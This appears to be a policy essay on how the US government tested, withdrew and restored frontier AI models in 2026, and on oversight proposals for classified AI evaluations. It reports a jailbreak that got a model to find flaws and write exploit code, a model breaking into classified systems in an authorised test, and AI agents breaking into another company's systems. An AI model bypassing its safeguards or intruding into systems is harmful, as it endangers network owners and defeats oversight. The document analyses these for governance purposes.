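The NSA also wants to use the models it judges. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), ordering defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. They are to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with companies, buy from several suppliers and give their staff the most advanced models without delay. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models".

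DiMolfetta points out that "access" could mean using a company's ordinary service, running a copy inside a government network, or testing how well a model can attack classified systems. Kosiba didn't say which he meant, or whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model. The order provides for limits on how the government may use a model during the 30 days, but it leaves the details to the unpublished framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the NSA, while testing a model, may also use it against a foreign network.

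Being a customer could bias the NSA in opposite directions. A low threshold would give it early access to more models, but if it relied on a company's model, it might not want to cause that company trouble. So civilians can't correct for the bias by assuming that the agency is too cautious or too lenient.

NSPM-11 also gives the government more leverage over suppliers. Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz explain in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Companies also may not disable or significantly alter a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, sees this as a sensible way to manage dependence on technology the government can't build itself. Horowitz, a former Pentagon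 official, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the memorandum's language suggests, but doubts that everyone will trust this White House to follow its own rules.

The memorandum forbids AI designed for unlawful surveillance of Americans but does not define the term, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. It also has a classified annex. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* adds that Rudd is among the officials who must help willing companies protect their models from theft. The NSA is thus a customer, a security adviser and a judge to the same few companies.

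Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how these roles can conflict. The company refused to drop two contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

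The NSA is part of the Pentagon, but it negotiated exceptions and kept experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos. This suggests that the NSA's specialists thought the model too useful to give up, and that the supply-chain label wasn't simply a technical judgement that Anthropic's products were unsafe.

In June the government's own restrictions interrupted that work. Some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access to Mythos 5 because of the export controls on Anthropic, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The administration later lifted the restrictions. The NSA evidently didn't get everything it wanted from civilians, though it is unclear whether anyone considered its needs before imposing the controls.

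The same month, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the NSA, said the agency's director, Rudd, had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed US official then told a journalist at The Economist that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised test of the security of internal networks. Although Warner has a security clearance, the public still can't tell whether he misunderstood or the official was playing down an embarrassing result.

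## Who decided on release: Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 in 2026

The US government first forced AI models off the market on 12 June 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 everywhere. He used nothing in Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed ten days earlier, and the designers of the classified benchmark still had seven weeks to finish it. The NSA had reportedly wanted such controls, but politicians made the decision, and they have shown the public little of the technical evidence for it.

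### The quarrel over who could use Mythos

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable to the public on 9 June with strong protections against hacking requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations in Project Glasswing could use it.

The government and Anthropic were already arguing about who belonged on that list. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, relay a Washington Post report that officials had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier version of Mythos, and that Anthropic then told them that about 50 more had received it. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic took days to identify the additional recipients, according to ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026), though a source close to the company said it quickly cut off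 a telecoms company when asked.

The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that the newspaper's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also executive chairman of Amazon, whose warning about Fable set off the crisis. The Post's report makes Amazon look less responsible by tracing the dispute to an earlier cause. But the White House gave a similar account of the earlier quarrel in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), saying it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before.

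Anthropic told the government several times that it planned to release Fable on 9 June, and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company. Another source close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested and approved Fable, the Miami Herald reported. If either source is right, the government changed its mind within three days of the release.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

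Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable to help with hacking-related work it was supposed to refuse. On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about Fable but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

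Accounts of Friday differ. An official said the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and wouldn't describe the threat. Lutnick, acting on Trump's instructions, then warned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21pm. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei rang back when he realised the letter would force him to take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. By about 10pm users had lost access.

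| Date | What happened next |
|---|---|
| 14–16 June | Anthropic's engineers meet officials in Washington, and the talks reach an impasse |
| 15 June | Security specialists and academics publish a letter asking the government to reverse the controls |
| 24 June | Lutnick discusses GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's Sam Altman, who tells his staff that its release will be limited |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to selected partners |
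| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Fable returns to the public |
| 7 July | OpenAI announces that it will release GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July |

### How an export control reached American customers

American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". The developer of a controlled model therefore needs a licence before a French engineer in Boston can use it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities, and the rule also covered its own foreign employees, so it could comply immediately only by switching the models off for everyone.

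Lutnick's letter relied on two powers, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had not previously used these powers to control remote access to a model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if nobody transferred the code or the technology behind it. Congress was also considering a bill to regulate remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought Commerce lacked the power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

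Commerce often sends companies private letters of this kind, but they usually concern particular foreign buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but Commerce can send a letter without their agreement. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review (S&P Global (2026)). So the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, had no formal vote on whether to impose the controls.

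### What danger did the government see?

Officials gave several reasons. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. In conversations with Anthropic, officials talked about the jailbreak. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Trump told Axios (2026) that he had come to see Anthropic itself as a national security threat.

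The jailbreak was a reason to withdraw Fable because it got around Fable's safeguards. But Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design, and people could use it for hacking without Amazon's jailbreak. The dispute over foreign access better explains the controls on Mythos. It also fits the order in which Lutnick lifted the controls, with Mythos going first to a list of organisations he had approved.

The jailbreak's seriousness is also in doubt. Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, also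 thought the government had overreacted. She told the Washington Examiner that officials had misread the research, because defenders need models to find flaws in this way.

A narrow bypass could still be a reasonable warning, because Fable's safety depended on its safeguards and the model underneath was as good at hacking as Mythos. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. If officials thought Amazon was close to one, stopping the release made sense. But they have published nothing to show that it was, and testing Amazon's method on other models would have quickly shown how much danger Fable added.

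### Who took part

The people with the most authority did not visibly have the most knowledge.

| Participant | Role | Information it had, as far as the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Took Jassy's warning, urged Amodei to comply and later pressed Commerce to restore access | Jassy's account of the jailbreak |
| Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Imposed the controls on Trump's instructions, then lifted them | His department's evaluation, which it has not published |
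| White House chief of staff Susie Wiles | Joined Bessent in pressing Commerce to restore access | Bessent's concerns about the financial system |
| National cyber director Sean Cairncross | Joined the technical talks, and his office helped ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | What officials and companies told him, including OpenAI's preview |
| CAISI, under Chris Fall | Tested Anthropic's safeguards and GPT-5.6 | Its own test results |
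| The NSA | Reportedly sought controls before Fable's release, then judged Anthropic's repairs | Its own experiments with Mythos and its intelligence on foreign hackers |
| Amazon | Warned the government | Its own jailbreak research |
| Anthropic | Withdrew and repaired the models | More about the models than anyone, but at first only a verbal account of the government's evidence |

The NSA reportedly asked for controls before 9 June and did not get them. The controls came later, after a company executive had spoken to a cabinet secretary, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that spies were overruling civilians. The NSA's warnings may still have made officials more willing to believe Jassy. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal told PBS that the government's own security and cyber experts had played a part. Transformer attributes the outcome to a "war of influence" among people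 close to the president, including business leaders.

Amazon acted as the adviser who knows more than the politician, a role that the theory of civilian control usually gives to a general. Its warning was more believable because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so a false alarm would have cost it money. Jassy said other companies' models worried him too, but this had no immediate effect on those models. An official told Axios that only Mythos was powerful enough to count as a national security threat.

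### Did CAISI's tests matter?

CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and someone reportedly briefed Fall on its capabilities. Transformer concludes that this work had little influence on the decision. The sequence of events supports that, because the government let the release go ahead and changed course only after Jassy called.

Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. A US official said that the government ran its own tests once it realised there was a problem. Only about a day passed between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter, though that was long enough to reproduce a jailbreak. Neither Kessler nor the official is reported to have said what the tests found, and CAISI had by then been told to stop publishing.

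Anthropic claims that CAISI found both its pre-shutdown safeguards and its new ones extraordinarily strong, which makes Kessler's account harder to accept. If the claim is right, CAISI's results gave little support for withdrawing Fable, though CAISI might still have wanted Anthropic to close the gap Amazon had found.

The tests mattered more to the models' return. Anthropic first argued it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA said its changes weren't good enough, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests. Agency heads approved the changes one after another.

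Lutnick could withdraw the models with one signature, but restoring them took the agreement of several agencies. This gave the technical experts, including the NSA, more power over the return than over the withdrawal. It also gave the government a chance to ask for more, and Anthropic promised earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for their research.

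### The request to OpenAI

Without a legal order, Cairncross's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials were concerned because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

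OpenAI's results partly support this. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the largest version did about as well as an earlier Mythos model on one test of exploiting flaws, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs and some of the parts needed for an attack but didn't assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI judged that the model fell below the company's most serious threshold for cyber risk.

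About 20 organisations got the preview, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The Information reported that Altman told staff the government was "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI said publicly that it had agreed to this because it was the best route to a wide release within weeks, and that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cites a source who said the company had received a green light, and quotes a White House official who objected that "No such permission is required or granted." The law did not require permission, but Lutnick had wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, and OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its two best products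 in a day. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the path in the executive order.

GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its preview, while Fable was offline for about 19 days. The delay caused by a voluntary request was not much shorter than the one caused by a legal order, though OpenAI avoided recalling a product that people were already using. Customers and Congress could identify Lutnick as the official who restricted Fable, but nobody outside the government knows who made the final decision on GPT-5.6.

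### The case for acting quickly

Officials described the controls as a last resort. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said the administration imposed them reluctantly after Amodei refused to act (Fortune, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of it would have happened if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic says Fable had already reached hundreds of millions of people. If the jailbreak had been as bad as officials feared, criminals could have used it during a month of careful study.

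The decision can also be defended on democratic grounds. Technical experts disagreed about the danger, and someone had to choose between a possible cyberattack and a certain loss to Anthropic's customers. Trump was elected, and he can dismiss Lutnick. If Feaver is right that civilians have a right to be wrong about war, they also had that right in this decision.

This is a good defence of acting on Friday night. It is less convincing about the following weeks, when the government had time to explain itself and mostly didn't. Voters can't hold a politician responsible for a bad decision if they can't find out what he knew when he made it. On 18 June members of Congress asked Commerce for its legal authority, factual basis and technical evaluation (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). A month later Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. Gregory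 Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies.

Anthropic didn't dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. It wanted Congress to create a clear and transparent process for doing so, based on technical facts. A law creating that process could still allow an emergency order if it required officials to publish their reasons within a few days or let the order lapse.

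### Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the new Super Intelligence Force. The week before, AI executives had signed what Trump described as a voluntary accord under which the industry would largely police itself.

Trump wanted the force to keep the United States ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. He also wanted it to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Besides Vance and Bessent, its members include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and Wiles.

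The force's legal basis is unclear. Trump announced it on social media, and *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026) mentions no statute, budget or staff. A president can ask his appointees to work together without a new law, but that gives them no new power over companies. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that by 19 October the force was concentrating on ways to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Ferguson's agency could be useful for this because it can take companies to court. The government would have to state its case there, which would be an improvement on a private letter.

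Clayton is a civilian by any ordinary definition. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, as Combs (2026) notes in *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*. The Senate held his confirmation hearing for the intelligence post only in July, so he had been in the job for less than three months. Feaver worried that Mattis would keep thinking like a Marine after he became defence secretary. Clayton is more likely to depend on intelligence officers for information than to think like one of them.

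Clayton's supporters can point to his reputation and his access to intelligence. Gold reports mostly positive reviews in Washington and quotes praise for him as "hyper-competent and a problem-solver with good instincts". He can read classified intelligence and question the people who produced it. During the June crisis, Lutnick and Bessent had authority, while much of the technical knowledge was in CAISI and the NSA. Clayton could bring authority and knowledge together, and as a former regulator he should know how to deal with companies that are reluctant to share bad news.

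The objection is that Clayton also leads the intelligence agencies, which have a stake in the decision. Suppose the NSA wants to hold back a model because it could expose flaws that the agency is exploiting abroad, while CAISI thinks the model is safe enough and the Treasury wants banks to have it. Clayton would have to weigh all three views fairly. Like the officer who runs both the NSA and Cyber Command, he could settle the disagreement before the president knew about it.

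Trump could reduce this risk by letting CAISI and the Treasury take their objections to him directly. Bessent can probably do so already, because he is a cabinet secretary with a seat on the force. CAISI's director is much more junior, and his centre's tests seem to have had little effect on the decision to withdraw Fable in June.

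## Proposals for checking classified AI tests

Clayton and the officials on his force all answer to the president, so any outside check on them has to come from Congress, the courts or people who don't work for the government. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways a legislature can watch an agency, which it calls police patrols and fire alarms. In police-patrol oversight, legislators look for problems themselves through audits, hearings and visits. In fire-alarm oversight, they give citizens, companies and campaign groups the means to examine an agency's decisions, and step in when somebody complains.

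McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress was sensible to prefer alarms, because other people then do most of the searching for problems. Responding to alarms also brings more political reward. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites earlier research that found routine oversight takes time and wins few votes, while answering an alarm gets headlines.

Secrecy prevents most of the alarms that MacDonald and McGrath (2016) describe, which groups raise when they dislike an agency's decision, because groups can't object to a decision they never hear about. In a classified AI test, the developer is the only outsider likely to learn the result, and it will complain only if the result is too harsh. If the NSA's tasks understated a model's danger, the developer would have no complaint, and the hospitals at risk wouldn't know there had been a test.

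Leaks can take the place of complaints. Senator Budd wrote his letter about CAISI after reading a newspaper story. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, Congress mostly trusted the intelligence agencies to regulate themselves until the 1970s, when the press reported that the CIA was spying on Americans. The Senate set up its intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. But a leak requires someone to take a risk, and it may come years after the decision.

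### The committees that are supposed to patrol

The two congressional intelligence committees do most of the oversight of the NSA. Zegart interviewed more than 80 officials, legislators and staff for *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, and nearly all of them thought oversight was bad and getting worse. She also compared the intelligence committees with other committees in Congress.

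| Measure | Intelligence committee | Other committees |
|---|---|---|
| House hearings in 2005 | 23 | Energy and Commerce 77, Foreign Affairs 104 |
| Bills the Senate committee considered per year, 1985–2005 | 6 | Foreign Relations 118, Commerce 241 |
| Senate members serving ten years or more, 1975–2008 | 15% | Armed Services 30%, Banking 31% |
| House members serving ten years or more, same period | 5% | Armed Services 32%, Banking 23% |
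| Change in Senate committee staff, 1977–2007 | Down 15% | Armed Services up 59% |

Only two of the 535 members of Congress in 2009 had worked in an intelligence agency. The House limited members of its intelligence committee to four terms, and the Senate also limited terms on its committee until 2005. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, said that learning the basics took half of a senator's eight years on it. One staff member estimated that fewer than half of the members came in to read the classified material.

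Zegart blames incentives for this. Intelligence work brings few jobs to a member's district, few interest groups lobby on it, and members can't tell voters what they have done. The intelligence committees also have little power over money. The Senate committee voted twice to cancel a satellite programme whose reported cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion, but the appropriations committees kept funding it.

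These figures are more than 15 years old, and the number of hearings is a poor measure of their quality. Zegart also points out that an agency may drop a bad idea because it fears a hearing, which the data would not show. Politicians also have more reason to learn about AI than about spy satellites, because companies and campaigners lobby on it constantly and the industry is concentrated in California. Jay Obernolte, who wrote the main House bills on testing, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, both represent districts there. But the Science Committee oversees NIST, while other committees oversee the NSA's classified work, so the members who know most about AI may not be able to read the results.

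Adding overseers may not help. Gibson (2017), in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight*, argues that when an agency has too many overseers, each leaves the work to the others, and the agency takes its requests to the friendliest. The satellite programme fits this argument well. A new overseer is therefore worth having only if it can see something the existing ones can't, or has a duty to check.

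### A second assessor

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres to check the assessments of frontier models. These centres are independently run laboratories that work mainly for the government. The federation's candidates include MITRE, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and part of the Institute for Defense Analyses. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't need AI companies' money, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. The federation concedes that a second assessor would add time and expense, but thinks these facilities make both manageable.

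Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision, but with a second opinion from people who had seen the classified evidence. The federation compares this to the government's approval of cloud services, in which outside assessors test a service before an agency authorises it.

The second opinion is worth more if the assessor uses different methods from the NSA. Suppose the NSA's test misses a dangerous ability one time in five. If a research centre has the same error rate but makes unrelated mistakes, both will miss the danger only one time in 25. If the centre instead reruns the NSA's own tasks in the same way, it will miss the same things, and the government will have paid for a second test without learning anything new.

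The centres may also be reluctant to contradict the NSA if they hope to renew their contracts. The federation counts their existing ties to the agencies as an advantage, but all of its candidates work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the NSA itself sponsors one of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses centre. Congress could reduce this problem by funding the second assessment separately and letting CAISI choose the assessor.

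The federation also wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access to models. This would cost little and would again give outsiders a way to alert Congress to problems. For example, a company that supplies software to rural hospitals could check whether it qualified, and complain to its senator if officials turned it down.

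### A legal basis for CAISI

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law. Roll Call (2026) reports that it would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, compared with the $10 million or less that Congress provided for 2026. Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, said the centre should perhaps get more than even the proposed amendments would have given it (Babin). But Transformer explains that a House rule stops a bill from authorising more than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million. Appropriators would still have to provide the money each year.

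The bill wouldn't give CAISI a say in releases or in the NSA's benchmark. It calls for a study of whether the centre should have more powers and whether it should leave NIST. Transformer reports that some legislators have considered moving it to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote growth may conflict with safety. Moving it to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would end the independence that gives its opinion most of its value.

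A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish and would probably help it recruit people who want stable jobs. It probably wouldn't have prevented the June instruction to stop publishing, since a commerce secretary can tell the staff of a statutory body to keep quiet unless the law forbids it. Congress could add a clause like the one in the Computer Security Act, requiring officials to tell two committees whenever they order CAISI to withhold a result. That would cost almost nothing and would let Congress learn of such orders without relying on a leak.

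### Licensed private auditors

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a more ambitious draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and let the centre pay experts up to the vice president's salary. CAISI's director would have a place in White House discussions of AI policy and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. In June 2026, this access would have put CAISI's test results before the officials deciding about Fable.

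CAISI would also license private auditors. Every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a sufficiently large model would have to hire one and give the auditor access to its records, staff and systems. The auditor would report to CAISI twice a year. A developer that refused access could face a fine of up to $1 million a day, which would hurt a company near the revenue threshold much more than a far larger one.

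The auditor would judge whether the developer had reduced the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level, but couldn't stop a release. Developers wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, according to Transformer. If a violation created an imminent risk of catastrophe, the auditor would have to tell the attorney general within a week.

These audits would complement the NSA's tests but not check them, because the auditors would see the company's evidence and not the classified benchmark. The draft also counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a gang directed a model step by step to shut down a hospital would not count under that clause, although it is one of the main dangers the NSA is supposed to measure. The draft does cover models that escape their developers' control, which the NSA's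 benchmark leaves out.

Each developer would choose its own auditor, much as companies choose their accountants, and an auditor known for harsh reports might struggle to find clients. To discourage lenient audits, the draft would require auditors to be independent of the AI industry and take away their licences if models they approved turn out to be unsafe. But it would also protect licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits after a catastrophe, which removes one reason to be careful.

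The public would learn little. Audit reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests, although CAISI would publish summaries of the overall findings. CAISI would also need a company's consent to publish information the company had given it. It is unclear from the draft whether this rule would cover test scores. If it did, developers could block the publication of their scores, which they can't do now.

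The audit provisions would lapse three years after the law passed, and the first audits wouldn't be due until the end of the first year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little. According to Transformer, the obstacle for most Democrats was a clause blocking state laws on AI development. In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others put the audits into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size.

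### The senators' letter

In August, lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" approach to AI, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). Two months later, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton and Kratsios asking for a more systematic one. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they wanted CAISI to lead the writing of measurable safety standards, and CAISI and the national laboratories to become federal test sites. They also wanted the government to open testing to universities, independent researchers and qualified companies.

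The tests would cover biological and chemical dangers, hacking, and whether a model tries to escape its test environment. The senators' plan would therefore let more people see evidence about more kinds of danger than the NSA's benchmark does. Energy Department laboratories also have secure facilities and people with clearances, which most universities lack.

But a letter has no legal force. The senators were asking two officials to share their control, and the president would still decide how much weight to give the results. More testers would also mean more places from which somebody could steal an unreleased model.

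None of these proposals had taken effect by early December 2026. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) is the source for the first bill's dates, and the House Science Committee is the source for the vote on it.

| Proposal | Last known step |
|---|---|
| Second assessors and criteria for trusted partners | Published on 9 October; no agency is known to have adopted either |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Introduced on 18 June; committee approved it 29–0 on 25 June |
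| Great American AI Act | Draft dated 2 June; not known to have been introduced as a whole |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced on 23 July; not known to have reached the House floor |
| Cantwell–Rounds letter | Sent in mid-October; no public reply known |

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In late August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act, and he wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Any bill Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

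### Checks that have worked on secret programmes

Congress already has several tools for overseeing secret work, and some have changed what agencies do. The NSA has an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can read classified files and reports to both Congress and the director. The inspector general and the NSA's compliance staff found that analysts had been searching one store of intercepted internet traffic for Americans, which the rules prohibited. The government told the surveillance court in October 2016. The judge delayed renewing the programme and criticised the agency's lack of candour. In April 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a foreign target, the practice that had made those searches so troubling.

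The watchdog mattered because a judge could then refuse to renew the programme. Executive Order 14409 gives nobody outside the executive a similar power over AI tests. An inspector general could still usefully check who changed the danger threshold and when, or how long the testers spent on elicitation, without being an expert in machine learning.

Inspectors general depend on the president to keep their jobs. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. The political scientist Elaine Kamarck also considers them ineffective, according to LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?*. She would create a permanent office in Congress to monitor agencies continuously. Such an office could employ a few AI specialists with security clearances and keep them longer than House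 members may serve on the intelligence committee.

Since 2015 the surveillance court, which usually hears only the government's side, has been able to appoint security-cleared outsiders to argue the other side. In 2018 outside advocates criticised the FBI's rules for searching intercepted communications for information about Americans. The court agreed with them, and an appeal court largely upheld its ruling. In 2019 the FBI began requiring agents to record their reasons before reading the results of certain searches, but the court later found that agents had carried out many thousands of further improper searches.

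Congress could let a developer appeal a classified test result to a judge. An advocate with a security clearance, helped by a cleared engineer, would read the tasks and argue that the score was wrong. A few advocates would cost little. But developers would appeal only harsh results, so the judge would also need an advocate who could challenge a decision that a model was harmless.

GAO, Congress's audit office, could do that without waiting for an appeal. Zegart counted about 1,000 GAO employees with top-secret clearance, but only 73 with access to the most sensitive intelligence. For more than 40 years, the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department kept GAO from auditing the CIA and many other intelligence agencies. A 2010 reform let the director of national intelligence decide GAO's role. Clayton now holds that post, so the person coordinating AI policy also has a say in whether GAO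 may audit the NSA's tests. An audit also doesn't guarantee change. GAO objected to the NSA's 1989 memorandum with NIST, but the two agencies kept the arrangement for another two decades.

Delayed publication would let outsiders check the tests without giving attackers much help. The public learned of the 2018 ruling against the FBI about a year later, when the government released it with some passages removed. The NSA could similarly retire its hacking tasks after 18 months, once newer models had made them too easy, and publish those that didn't reveal its methods. Researchers could then see whether the tasks had resembled real attacks. Their findings would come too late to correct a particular decision, but testers would have a reason to do their work well if they knew other experts would eventually read it. The NSA would probably want to choose which tasks were safe to publish, so somebody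 else would have to review what it held back.

### Do outside experts make civilians more independent?

In late 2026 the largest AI companies began letting independent testers work inside them. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

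This gives civilians a source of knowledge that no security agency controls. METR doesn't share the NSA's conflict of interest over software flaws. Its staff can also see how a model behaves inside the company over months, which a 30-day government examination can't show.

But these evaluators depend on the companies for access. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate panel in September that METR had investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation. In that incident, AI agents broke into another company's systems. Johnson adds that nondisclosure agreements stop METR's researchers from discussing parts of the investigation, although they may publish some findings, including those about catastrophic risks. Painter also said that companies now use AI for much of their monitoring of other AI systems. An evaluator who relies on these monitors' records will not see problems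 they failed to detect.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois is the first state to require this. Because the audits are required by law, a developer that disliked a report couldn't end them, but they won't give anyone access to the NSA's benchmark. If Congress passed the Great American AI Act as drafted, its ban on state laws about AI development might suspend the audits before the first one was due.

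Relying on METR as well as the NSA still leaves civilians depending on other people, but the two have different biases, which a president can use to weigh their advice. If METR warned that a model was dangerous, it would be risking its relationship with the company, so the president should take the warning seriously. Reassurance from METR would deserve less weight because it carries no such risk. If the NSA and METR disagreed, the president would at least know to ask why.

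He would still need the NSA to tell him what foreign hackers can already do. METR's staff can't check the NSA's account or the classified tasks without Top Secret clearances, which take about eight months on average to get.
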